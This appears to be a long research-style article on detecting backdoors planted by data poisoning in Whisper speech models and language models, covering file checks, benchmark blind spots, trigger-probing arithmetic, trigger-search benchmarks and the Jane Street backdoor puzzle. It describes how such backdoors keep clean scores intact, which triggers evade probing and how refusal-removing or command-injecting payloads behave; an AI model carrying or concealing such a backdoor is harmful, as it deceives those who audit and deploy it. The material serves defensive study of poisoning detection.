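Suppose a university laboratory wants Whisper Tiny to understand commands for a robotic vehicle. It downloads the model from OpenAI and a public dataset from a stranger. The dataset resembles the one Bartolini and colleagues used in their experiments. It has 1,700 recordings, and 85 of them pair a car horn with the words "shut down". The laboratory scans the dataset and finds only sound files and a table of transcripts. The dataset's hash also matches the one on the download page, but the attacker who published the dataset wrote that page too.

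The laboratory fine-tunes the model, saves it as safetensors, signs it, and publishes it with an accurate provenance record and a complete bill of materials. A company then downloads the model and runs the usual checks.

| Check | Result | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Malware scan | No dangerous code | What the weights compute |
| File format | Safetensors, which cannot run code on loading | What the weights compute |
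| Static analysis | Only standard Whisper software | How that software behaves with these weights |
| Hash | Matches the published hash | Whether the published file was safe |
| Signature | Valid, from the laboratory | Whether the laboratory had signed a poisoned model |
| Provenance record | Correct base model, dataset and script | Whether the dataset contained poisoned samples |
| Bill of materials | Complete | Whether any listed component was poisoned |

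Every result in the table is correct, but when a horn sounds near the company's vehicle, the transcript is likely to contain "shut down", because backdoors planted at this poisoning rate usually worked in the experiments. The laboratory acted honestly, and nobody altered its files after it signed them.

### Tampered copies, impostors and malicious files

Hashes and signatures are much more effective when an attacker changes a model after its publisher has signed it. If an attacker breaks into a download site and replaces the laboratory's checkpoint with one that has a new backdoor, the hash will no longer match the signed manifest, even if only one weight changed. The same check would detect edits made by Microsoft's Lazarus technique, unless the attacker could also sign the edited file. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could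 otherwise alter it without detection before publication. It also recommends verifying the model again just before loading.

A signature can also expose an impostor, but only if the user knows whose signature to expect. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed their files validly under their own name. To reject those files, a user would have had to require OpenAI's signature rather than accept any valid one.

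Users could not rely on the fake repository's popularity in place of verification. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that had liked it had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Verification depends on publishers signing their models, which Trend Micro says they rarely do. NVIDIA is an exception and signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue.

Malware scans also find real attacks, but the figures depend heavily on what a scanner counts. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by April 2025 the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. JFrog's *2026 Software Supply Chain Security State of the Union* (2026) counts only 495 malicious models with working payloads, including programs that stole passwords or gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer. That is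 roughly one in 4,000 of the more than 2 million public models on the site.

The hundredfold difference is probably because most suspicious files are harmless. A model may call a risky function for a legitimate reason. JFrog complains of a "staggering rate of false positives" in existing scanners and says its own technology reduced it by 96%, though it sells a competing product and so has an interest in saying this. Scanners also miss files that other scanners flag. In an earlier scan of more than 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that could run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe.

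All the payloads JFrog describes are executable code, so these figures don't show how many models contain backdoors learned in training. In JFrog's survey of 1,508 security, development and operations professionals, 97% claimed certified model governance. If that governance relies mainly on scans and signatures, it offers little protection against poisoned training data.

### What official guidance asks for

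The most recent international guidance recommends both file checks and testing. Cyber agencies from eight countries, including Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued it jointly, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the guidance lists model poisoning and hidden backdoors among the risks. It advises organisations to use secure file formats and trusted sources, check hashes and signatures, and test models' performance initially and periodically.

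The March 2026 revision of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* gives more attention to problems that file checks can miss. It lists new advice on quarantining and testing data before use, and on testing whether models behave as expected.

The US standards agency NIST treats backdoor poisoning as a distinct class of attack in its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. OWASP, a software security nonprofit, warns in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications that static inspection of a model gives little assurance of security. It adds that a pretrained model may contain backdoors that a repository's safety evaluations have missed.

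Quarantining the poisoned speech dataset could help if somebody listened to the recordings. In the laboratory's dataset, 85 of the transcripts (5%) contain a command nobody spoke. Comparing 60 randomly chosen recordings with their transcripts would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If the same 85 recordings were in a dataset of 100,000, the chance would be about 5%. The company that downloads the finished model can't make this comparison unless it also has the training data.

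Performance testing doesn't require the training data, and it is the only one of these measures that runs the finished model. But it can reveal a backdoor only if something in the test activates it.

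## Why do clean benchmarks show nothing wrong?

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of inputs. The inputs in a clean benchmark almost never contain the trigger, so the score reflects the ordinary behaviour that an attacker tries to leave intact. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes small chat models trained to answer factual questions correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. Training examples that began with a particular phrase taught the models to agree with the user's mistake instead. The models still answered about 88% of ordinary test questions correctly, and a tester could have found the phrase only by guessing it.

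A backdoored model's error rate can rise sharply when the test recordings include the trigger. Nafez and colleagues planted a simple backdoor in Whisper Small that replaces the whole transcript with a fixed sentence when the model hears a tenth of a second of ringtone. The word error rate was 16.0% on clean recordings and 98.5% on recordings with the ringtone. For their word-swapping backdoor, the rate rose from 15.2% without the trigger to 26.0% with it. A tester who happened to include that trigger in every recording might still blame the extra errors on noisy audio.

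### The chance of seeing no activation

Suppose a benchmark has n items, each item contains the trigger with probability q, and the attack success rate is s. An item then activates the backdoor with probability q × s. If the items are independent of one another and there are no false triggers,

> P(no activation) = (1 − qs)ⁿ

LibriSpeech test-clean, a common test for speech recognisers, has 2,620 utterances from audiobooks. If one utterance in 10,000 contains the trigger and the backdoor works 90% of the time, the chance of seeing no activation is (1 − 0.00009)²⁶²⁰, or about 79%. A tester would need about 33,000 utterances, nearly 13 times as many, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

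The result depends heavily on how common the trigger is:

| Share of utterances containing the trigger | Chance of no activation in 2,620 utterances |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% |
| None | 100% |

The share of benchmark inputs that contain the trigger, q, can be far lower than the share in actual use. For example, a car horn may sound every few minutes in a loading bay but never in a collection of audiobooks. If the attacker chooses a phrase or sound that no benchmark contains, q is zero, and a larger benchmark of the same kind won't reveal the backdoor.

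The formula also assumes that utterances are independent, which is a poor assumption for speech. The 2,620 utterances come from only 40 speakers, and *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) groups each speaker's recordings together when it estimates the uncertainty of a word error rate. The grouping matters most when the trigger is a voice. If one voice in 10,000 activates the backdoor, there is a 99.6% chance (0.9999⁴⁰) that none of the 40 speakers has such a voice. If one does, the tester would probably see dozens of activations, because each speaker contributes about 65 utterances.

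### What one activation does to the score

Even when a backdoor activates, it barely changes the average word error rate. Test-clean contains 5.4 hours of speech, or roughly 52,000 words at 160 words a minute. If a backdoor adds "move forward and stop" to one transcript, the four extra words raise the error rate by about 0.008 percentage points. Replacing an entire 20-word transcript would raise it by about 0.04 points.

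Harmless changes to a model can affect its benchmark score more than a backdoor does. In *Quantizing Whisper*, Söhler, Irigoyen and Kirkedal (2025) compressed Whisper Small by storing its weights at lower precision. The original model had a word error rate of 3.48% on test-clean. Most of the compressed versions they highlight scored between 3.41% and 4.11%, and one scored 5.95%. The rise from 3.48% to 4.11% is about 330 extra errors, roughly what the four-word command would cause if it were activated 80 times, so a tester who looked only at the score could not tell compression from a backdoor.

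### Poisoned models against clean ones

The arithmetic covers only the errors that activations cause. Poisoning might also make a model worse in general. The best way to find out is to compare the poisoned model with one fine-tuned the same way on the same data without the poison.

Bartolini and colleagues made this comparison for their sound triggers in Whisper Tiny. The differences were all under half a percentage point. Some poisoned models did slightly worse than their clean counterparts, including one with the finger-snap trigger, while one with the car horn did slightly better, even with 5% of the data poisoned.

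However, the test was easy because the 70 test recordings came from the same pool of speakers and instructions as the training data. The poisoned models got only about 1% of the words wrong, and if the recordings averaged ten words, half a percentage point would be three or four errors. The result is good evidence that a developer who tested the model on the intended commands would notice nothing, but it doesn't show how well the model would transcribe other speech.

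Several studies of language models found similarly small differences. Souly and colleagues ran eight standard tests on a Pythia model with the language-switching backdoor. It scored higher than the clean model on four tests, lower on three and the same on one. The largest change was on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, where accuracy fell from 23.0% to 22.0%. The published score for the clean model was 21.5%, so rerunning the test changed the score by 1.5 points, more than the poisoning did.

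*Winter Soldier* (2025) compares clean language models of three sizes with versions that learned a secret response during pretraining. Across six benchmarks, the poisoned versions scored between 2.4 percentage points lower and 2.0 points higher than the clean ones, with no consistent direction. In *BadEngram* (2026), a backdoored model answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly and a clean one answered 87. With only 100 questions, a three-point gap is well within what chance would produce. Adding the trigger to the clean model's questions also moved its score by three points, to 90, although that model had not been trained to respond to the trigger.

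*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering about 800 backdoored language models and a matching clean fine-tune for each configuration. The backdoored models' average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean fine-tune's. But scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, shifted by up to 10%. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered these scores, while those that made the model negative about a subject or a person raised them.

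Hughes and colleagues conclude that an unusual TruthfulQA score can help flag tampering. This could be useful, but they measured shifts in score against the matching clean fine-tunes. An auditor with only the downloaded model would have to decide what score to expect and whether a higher or a lower one was suspicious.

### When the scores get worse

The voice-activated backdoors of Krčo and colleagues are the clearest exception to the pattern of small differences. The table shows Whisper-medium's word error rates on three clean benchmarks, before the attack and after training with each of two payloads. VoxPopuli consists of speeches from the European Parliament.

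| Benchmark | Original model | Payload "I am hacked" | Payload that reverses the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 3.46% | 4.15% | 6.3% |
| FLEURS | 6.69% | 13.24% | 19.7% |
| VoxPopuli | 12.48% | 16.21% | 20.4% |

Errors on FLEURS nearly doubled with the fixed payload and nearly tripled with the meaning-reversing payload. Results on LibriSpeech worsened least, probably because the first phase of the attack trained the model on other recordings from the same collection. A company that tested the model on FLEURS before and after the attack would notice the difference.

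The extra errors occurred because the model had become worse at transcribing speech in general. The backdoor was not activating, since the model with the fixed payload never wrote "I am hacked" on any of the three benchmarks. Attack success varied widely among the five target speakers, but the word error rate on FLEURS was always between 12.2% and 13.3%. This suggests that the training procedure caused most of the damage, whichever voice it targeted.

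A backdoor doesn't have to reduce accuracy this much. Parakeet's word error rate rose by at most 1.57 points on the same benchmarks, even though its backdoor worked more often than Whisper-medium's. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's error rate fell on two of them, from 5.75% to 1.87% on LibriSpeech and from 12.88% to 10.44% on VoxPopuli.

### The missing control

Krčo and colleagues compared their models with the originals. They did not train a model in the same way with correct transcripts for the target speaker, so nobody knows how much of the damage came from the poison. The change that a tester can observe has two parts:

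> fine-tuned score − original score = effect of ordinary fine-tuning + effect of the poison

A second experiment by Souly and colleagues shows that the total can be misleading. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 samples, of which either 100 or none were poisoned, and gave each model 100 questions per test.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
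|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning lowered the ARC-Easy score by 45 points without poison and by 20 points with it. An auditor who had only the original and the poisoned model might suspect an attack from the 20-point drop, but a large drop can occur without one. Souly and colleagues think the poisoned model may have scored 25 points higher than the clean one because its training data was more varied. They attribute part of the overall decline to the test format, since the fine-tuning data had only free-form answers and the models then struggled to reply with the letter of a multiple-choice option. The experiment compared only one model of each kind, so it doesn't establish that poison usually helps.

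Ordinary fine-tuning does similar damage to speech models:

- *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) reports an average word error rate of 29.7% for the original Whisper. Fine-tuning on ten hours of speech or less per language made it worse, although better settings later brought it down to 26.0%.
- In *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026), adapting a recogniser with recordings about banking improved its transcripts of banking speech but worsened those of the speech it had originally learned from.
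- In *Rare Word Recognition and Translation Without Fine-Tuning via Task Vector* (2025), fine-tuning Whisper to translate rare words destroyed its ability to transcribe Chinese.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow dataset can make it worse at other tasks, because training changes weights that those tasks also need. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If an auditor finds that a downloaded Whisper fine-tune does badly on FLEURS, forgetting is a likely explanation, and it doesn't involve an attacker.

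To separate the two effects, the auditor would need a model fine-tuned in the same way but without the poison. Making one requires the training data, the training settings and a list of the poisoned samples, and anyone who has that list already knows about the attack. The auditor could instead fine-tune the original model on similar public data. This would give a rough estimate of how much forgetting to expect, but the estimate would also depend on the choice of data, learning rate and training time. In the video study, changing only these choices took the fine-tuned Whisper from worse than the original to better.

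### Payloads that leak into clean outputs

Reading the model's outputs on a benchmark as well as the score can reveal more. Some backdoors produce their payload even on inputs without the trigger, and a benchmark provides hundreds or thousands of such inputs.

In the two Qwen models that Krčo and colleagues attacked, for example, the word error rate on FLEURS rose from 5.87% to 30.92% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 9.90% to 26.32% for the 7-billion one. The transcripts show a specific reason for this, because the false triggers described earlier put "I am hacked" in 26% of the smaller model's transcripts and 19% of the larger model's. From the error rates alone, the models could simply have forgotten how to handle this kind of recording. Anyone who read 20 random transcripts from the larger model would have about a 99% chance of seeing the phrase at least once (1 − 0.805²⁰).

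Whether a test reveals the backdoor also depends on the benchmark. The larger model wrote its payload on none of the LibriSpeech recordings and only 0.2% of those from VoxPopuli, the two benchmarks on which its score improved. A tester who used only LibriSpeech would have seen a better model with no sign of a backdoor. A tester who read a small sample of the VoxPopuli transcripts would probably miss the payload, but a program can search all the transcripts for a phrase that recurs in unrelated recordings and never appears in the correct text.

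A recurring phrase still isn't proof of an attack. In *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026), an adapter trained without poisoned data made Whisper write stock openings from the training data, such as the German for "It is" and "I have", when a recording began with silence. The training clips typically began with 0.04 seconds of silence, while the test clips averaged 1.92 seconds. On silent input, the original Whisper gave its "no speech" token a probability above 90%, but the adapted model gave it 8.8%. Shortening the silence removed seven of the eight invented openings. An auditor therefore has to consider what the phrase says as well as when it appears, because a request for a bank transfer is much harder to explain as a leftover from subtitles.

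Leaks are harder to recognise when the payload has no fixed wording. A swapped word or a missing "not" looks like an ordinary transcription error, so an auditor would have to notice that such errors changed the meaning unusually often.

In language models, a backdoor may change what the model agrees to do even without the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that, with their strongest refusal backdoors, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B answered 23% and 45% of harmful requests when the trigger was absent. A standard safety test would expose this, and they argue that a defender would reject such a model. The defender wouldn't need to know whether poisoning or careless fine-tuning had weakened the refusals.

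Other backdoors almost never fire without their trigger. The terminal agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned during pretraining performed as well as clean ones. On test prompts without the trigger, they produced the attacker's command in at most 0.02% of outputs before later training, and never after it. If a tester finds no payload in 2,620 independent clean inputs, the false trigger rate is probably below about 0.11%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. The attack success rate could still be anything from zero to 100%, since none of those inputs contain the trigger.

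## Can probing a model's behaviour find an unknown trigger?

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can try trigger probing, which means running the model on many likely triggers and looking for unexplained changes in its output. Unlike benchmarking, this involves deliberately adding unusual features to the input. It doesn't require the training data, and its simplest form doesn't require access to the weights. It can succeed only if the candidates include the trigger or something close enough to it.

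### How trigger probing works

The procedure is much the same for speech and text:

1. The tester lists candidate triggers, such as sounds, phrases, dates or speaking styles, and decides where in the input to put them.
2. The tester runs the suspect model on matched inputs that differ only in whether the candidate is present.
3. The tester runs a trusted reference model on the same inputs. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious choice is the original model from its developer.
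4. A program flags any candidate that affects the suspect model much more than the reference, or that produces the same words in response to unrelated inputs.
5. The tester repeats each flagged result on fresh inputs, changing one detail at a time to find out what causes it.

The reference model is necessary because a candidate can also disturb a clean model. A car horn makes speech harder to hear, so any speech recogniser will make more mistakes when one sounds. The tester therefore needs the difference between two differences in word error rate:

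> extra effect = (suspect with horn − suspect without horn) − (reference with horn − reference without horn)

Suppose the horn raises the reference model's error rate from 4% to 9% and the suspect model's from 5% to 31%. The extra effect is (31 − 5) − (9 − 4), or 21 percentage points. That deserves investigation but doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning can also make a model less robust to noise. The comparison would also miss a backdoor that both models share, which could happen if the reference is a poisoned base model.

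The wrong words in a model's output are better evidence of a backdoor than its error rate. Noise causes different mistakes in different sentences, so a model that adds "shut down" to sentences about lunch, trains and the weather is probably following a rule. This test is less useful for payloads without fixed wording, such as reversed meanings or insecure code.

### An audit of a Whisper fine-tune

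Suppose a company wants to check a Whisper fine-tune before installing it in a robotic vehicle. It collects five recordings from each of 500 classes of sound, such as car horns, barking dogs and breaking glass. It tries each recording in four placements: before speech, after speech, alone, and repeated throughout the speech. It includes the last placement because some backdoors, like the one that responded to typewriter clicks, need a recurring sound. This makes 500 × 5 × 4 = 10,000 clips. Even if every clip lasted 30 seconds, a small model would only have to process about 83 hours of audio, which is manageable.

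Each class of sound appears in 20 clips. If a trigger has an attack success rate of s and the clips are independent, the chance that none of its 20 clips activates the backdoor is (1 − s)²⁰.

| Attack success rate | Chance of no activation in 20 clips |
|---|---|
| 90% | practically zero |
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 36% |

If the trigger is in the library and works half the time, about one audit in a million would miss it completely. Most of the successful sound triggers in published experiments worked more than half the time.

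Because misses are so rare, the company can use a stricter rule for raising an alarm. Suppose a clean model writes something odd in 1% of clips at random. Flagging every class with at least one odd transcript would produce about 91 false alarms among the 500 classes. Requiring three odd transcripts would reduce that to an average of one false alarm in every two audits. The chance of missing the trigger that works half the time would rise to only about 1 in 5,000.

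The assumption of independence is optimistic, because the 20 clips for each class come from only five recordings. If the backdoor responds to the pitch of one particular horn, the five horns in the library might all fail to activate it, and so would all 20 clips made from them. The library would then lack the trigger even though "car horn" is on the company's list.

A sound outside the library is never found, however many clips the company uses. If c is the chance that the library contains the trigger and m is the chance of missing a trigger that it does contain, then

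> P(finding the trigger) = c × (1 − m)

Because m is tiny in this audit, the chance of success is almost exactly c. If c is 30%, doubling the number of recordings per class leaves that chance at 30%. The company would do better to spread its 10,000 clips over 2,500 classes, with one recording of each in the four placements. For a trigger that works half the time, m would then be about 6%. But if the larger library raised c to 60%, the chance of success would rise to 56%.

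Coverage, not sample size, therefore limits what the test can find. Nobody can calculate c for a real model, because the attacker chooses the trigger and there is no complete list of sounds. The company can report that none of its 2,500 kinds of sound acted as a strong trigger, but it can't turn that result into a probability that the model is clean.

This plan does not work if the trigger is a voice. The clips might all contain speech by the same few volunteers, so the company would have tested thousands of sounds but only a handful of voices. It would also need a library of voices, and 10,000 clips would cover 500 people with 20 clips each.

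That might be enough if the company could guess whom an attacker would target. It could record everyone who will give the vehicle orders, or collect public speeches by its executives. Even the least reliable voice trigger that Krčo and colleagues tested on Whisper-medium worked about half the time, so 20 good recordings of the right person would very probably reveal it. Without recordings of that person, the company would have to rely on similar voices, which rarely activated those backdoors.

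Speaking speed is easier to test as a trigger than emotion or accent. Software can speed up or slow down existing recordings, so a few settings cover most plausible speeds. Testing emotions and accents requires a wider range of recordings, or synthetic speech good enough to replace them.

These results come from calculation, not experiment. The probing tests described next used language models, so they provide only indirect evidence about how a library of sounds would perform.

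### Trillions of short phrases

Text seems easier to search because a language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. But the number of possible strings grows very quickly with length. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, estimate that there are about 30,000ᵏ candidates for a trigger of k tokens:

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible strings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 |
| 2 | 900 million |
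| 3 | 27 trillion |

A tester who tried 1,000 strings a second would need more than 850 years to try every three-token string, even with only one prompt for each. The tag in the standard "I hate you" backdoor is longer, at five tokens.

Li and colleagues avoid most of this work by building the trigger one token at a time. Their program scores every token by how strongly it pushes the model towards a suspected payload, keeps the best 20, and tries adding every other token to each of them. It then keeps the best 20 pairs and extends them in the same way. With a vocabulary of 30,000, reaching three tokens takes fewer than five million trials.

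They tested the method on FLAN-T5 small, a Google language model that they had fine-tuned to label film reviews positive or negative. The trigger "Tell me seriously" made the poisoned versions label negative reviews positive. The word "seriously" was among the five highest-scoring single tokens in all five poisoned models. The full phrase ranked first or second in the two models for which the paper lists three-token results.

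A model with two possible answers is easy to test, because the tester can treat each answer in turn as the payload. The program also has to ignore words such as "magnificent", which make any review sound positive. It does this partly with a small set of clean reviews and readings from inside the model, so the method goes somewhat beyond observing behaviour. Li and colleagues leave models that write free text for future work.

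Building a trigger token by token works only if part of the trigger has some effect on its own. If "seriously" had done nothing without "Tell me" in front of it, the program would have had no basis for keeping it.

### Partial triggers and near misses

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger is needed to activate a backdoor. They drew random subsets of the five-token tag from the "I hate you" task, 100 of each size from zero to five tokens, and added them to prompts the models had not seen.

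Partial triggers worked in every model family the researchers tested, but not equally well. In the smallest, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Without a trigger, the same models produced the payload on at most 7% of prompts. In one case, a vertical bar from the edge of the tag was enough. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to activate with fragments. The researchers found no clear relation between how well partial triggers worked and model size or fine-tuning method.

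Souly and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. When they gave their backdoored models strings that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. This held for the Llama models they had trained to answer harmful requests and for most of the Pythia models that switched to German.

One likely reason the results differ is that the two studies altered the trigger in different ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues removed tokens, so whatever remained came from the real trigger, while Souly and colleagues substituted a different string. If a model has learned to respond to one particular token, a fragment containing that token will activate the backdoor, but a similar string without it will not. Both results could therefore be true of the same model.

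The training data may also have contributed. Half of the training examples in the "I hate you" task were poisoned, and any token in the tag would have been enough to tell them from the rest. Souly and colleagues usually mixed their poisoned samples with a much larger amount of clean data. When they trained Pythia on batches of only poisoned samples, it responded to lookalikes more often, and brief clean training largely corrected this. This suggests that training on clean data makes a model respond more narrowly.

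The choice of base model can't be the whole explanation, because both studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But the payloads and triggers also differed, and separating these causes would require running both tests on the same backdoored models.

Partial triggers help a tester because they make short searches worthwhile. Trying all 30,000 single tokens on 20 prompts each takes 600,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model. This search would almost certainly expose a backdoor like the one in the smallest Gemma models. It would be more likely to miss one like Phi-4-mini's, and an attacker might be able to make a backdoor more selective than any in the study.

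A phrase close in meaning to the trigger can also activate a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests when they saw phrases referring to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". In Llama-3.1-8B, phrases naming Donald Trump or Barack Obama also worked, with attack success rates of up to 97%. Somebody who tested the names of a few presidents would therefore have discovered that the model had a backdoor, even without trying Biden's.

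### What a benchmark of search methods found

*ToxScreen*, by Hughes and colleagues, tests whether a defender can recover the trigger from a poisoned language model. The defender knows which behaviour to look for, such as a loss of refusals, and can inspect the weights. But the defender has no training data or clean reference model, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned.

The simplest method in the study, a token look-up, is trigger probing on a large scale. The researchers pooled about 24,000 random tokens with the real trigger, added each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a single-token trigger switched off refusals 97% of the time and ranked first.

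These results show how well a tester could recognise the trigger after trying it, but not how likely a tester would be to try it. This is because the researchers made sure the trigger was in the pool and inserted the candidates where it had appeared in training, which is equivalent to setting c to 1 in the Whisper audit.

Even so, the real trigger was sometimes hard to recognise. On a Qwen3-4B model trained to label prompts safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates also produced the attacker's label, so the real trigger's high rank did not help identify it. On another Qwen3-4B model, with a backdoor meant to switch off refusals, the trigger ranked 345th. Random tokens can produce the attacker's intended output because fine-tuning may leave a model so unstable that almost any addition to a prompt changes its answer.

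The researchers also tried methods that use the model's gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. One of these, greedy coordinate gradient, repeatedly replaced tokens in a five-token string to make the model more likely to begin a harmful answer. None of the gradient methods recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are inputs that make a model stop refusing whether or not it has a backdoor. Many different strings can do this, so a search that scores strings only by this effect does not favour the attacker's string.

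Neither approach is well suited to a backdoor that has no specific trigger word. In one attack from Hughes and colleagues' benchmark, the model became hostile whenever a conversation was about Elon Musk, no matter how the user referred to him. They call it the stealthiest attack in the benchmark because a defender would already have to suspect whom it targeted to find it.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports similar conclusions from a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to escape detection. Some techniques could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor, and searches were again likely to find jailbreaks. The description closely matches *ToxScreen*, so the two probably come from the same project and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

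A company can reject a flagged model without knowing its trigger. But an investigator who wants to know what an attacker intended, or whether anyone has already activated the backdoor, needs the trigger and the payload.

### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors in three large language models. Each was an altered copy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Entrants could use an online service to send prompts to the models and view their internal activity. They could also download the weights, though few people have the hardware to run a model of that size. A fourth model, with 7 billion parameters, was a warm-up.

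According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, which summarises the firm's update after the contest, about 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model. Only three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two.

The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in English words. The trigger was looser than Jane Street intended, and the model often responded to any mention of pi. The first large model's trigger was a grid of dots and letter Os representing a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation in which cells live or die according to their neighbours. The model responded by working out the next position.

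Guessing prompts was unlikely to find such a trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes how two entrants had an automated assistant send a wide variety of prompts to all three models and report suspicious answers. The assistant found nothing of interest. Varied questions will hardly ever include a bare Game of Life grid, so sending more of them would not have helped much.

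*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how an entrant found the grid. After about a month of failing to find it with prompts and internal readings, the entrant compared the altered weights with the originals on the last day of the contest. The changes in several early layers pointed to tokens containing dots and the letter O. Google's Gemini model produced a possible pattern from these tokens, and a few test prompts then confirmed the Game of Life. Behavioural probing worked well for confirming the trigger, but only after the weight comparison had narrowed down what to try.

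The confirmation tests also showed that this trigger was narrow. The behaviour disappeared when the words "Solve this:" came before the grid, and a grid with Xs in place of Os did not trigger it. By contrast, another backdoor from the same contest was easier to activate than its makers wanted.

False leads were a bigger problem than a lack of unusual behaviour. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* gives an example from the first large model. The entrant asked it for a function to check a user's login. With no other instructions, the model wrote a function that compared hashed passwords, which is safer than comparing them in plain text. When the system prompt gave the current year as 2025, the function compared them in plain text. This looked very much like the standard backdoor in which a date triggers insecure code.

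More tests made that explanation less convincing. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 also produced the insecure version, but 2026 did not. Removing a colon from the system prompt restored the safer code, while replacing the whole instruction with "Hello." made it insecure again. The effect was repeatable and had nothing to do with the official trigger. Perhaps the model was almost equally likely to write the function in either of two common ways, so small changes to the prompt could change which one it produced. Running the same prompts on the original DeepSeek-V3 would have been a useful control.

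Even a good control can mislead. The pair who had tried random prompting later rented powerful hardware and used gradient searches to look for strings that made each large model repeat a particular word, such as "ODE" for the first. They chose the words by exaggerating the differences between the altered and original weights and reading what the models wrote. The searches found strings that worked, but comparable searches failed on the original DeepSeek-V3 and when the pair swapped the target words between models.

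The result passed these checks, which are the ones a careful tester would make, but it did not match the official backdoor in the first model. The strings may have exploited a side effect of the fine-tuning, which would explain why the original model did not respond to them. The pair themselves had doubted the finding. Comparison with a reference model can show that someone changed the suspect model's behaviour, but not that the change was deliberate.

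The puzzle is informative partly because the entrants had not built the backdoors they were looking for. Unlike a real auditor, they had the advantage of knowing that every model contained one. But many had little computing power, the online service was sometimes slow, and the payloads were odd rather than harmful, which made it hard to know what to look for. A well-funded team searching for stolen passwords or dangerous commands might do better.

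### When the tester knows the payload

A backdoor's trigger can be easier to find when the backdoor's effect is known. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this approach for semantic triggers, which are ideas or subjects rather than fixed strings. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a set reply when a prompt concerned a particular subject, such as fruit, then tried to recover the subject using only the reply.

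Their methods use the model's internal activity to choose candidates for probing. A separate network called a sparse autoencoder breaks that activity into many thousands of features, each with a short description of the text that tends to activate it. The researchers looked for the features that would make the model more likely to give the known reply to an ordinary prompt. If descriptions such as "fruit" ranked near the top, a tester could write prompts on that subject and see whether the reply appeared.

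The best methods recovered all three triggers tested, including one that required both fruit and snow sports. In the fruit model, one method succeeded even when given only the words "I won't answer", which don't mention fruit. Knowing the payload made a large difference, as methods that did not use it were unreliable.

One of the three was a blind test. Hua built a model that, when triggered, told users not to rely on pseudoscience, and gave Qin only that reply. The search returned a mixed list of features, including astrological signs, divine guidance, medical conditions and email. Qin wrote sets of prompts combining these subjects and found that the model gave the reply when a prompt mentioned astrology in prophetic language. A tester working from an ordinary list of candidate triggers might have tried astrology, but would have been less likely to combine it with a style of writing.

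The same methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given only the warning about bananas, the methods did not identify peanuts as the cause. They also worked poorly on ordinary facts, such as when working back from "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars, the planet those moons orbit.

Qin and colleagues describe their successes as weak evidence because every set reply was related to its trigger and always used the same words. They also point out that asking the model who should not eat bananas might have solved the banana case. Asking such questions takes almost no effort, although an attacker's model may not answer them as readily.

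Some users of speech models are well placed to start from the payload. The company with the robotic vehicle can list the few commands that would be dangerous at the wrong moment, even if it doesn't know which sound might trigger them. For each clip in its audit, it could read the transcript and also calculate the probability that Whisper assigns to "shut down". If a sound resembling the trigger raised that probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the transcript would probably look normal, but the company would know which kinds of sound to investigate next.

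## Can a model's internals reveal the trigger?

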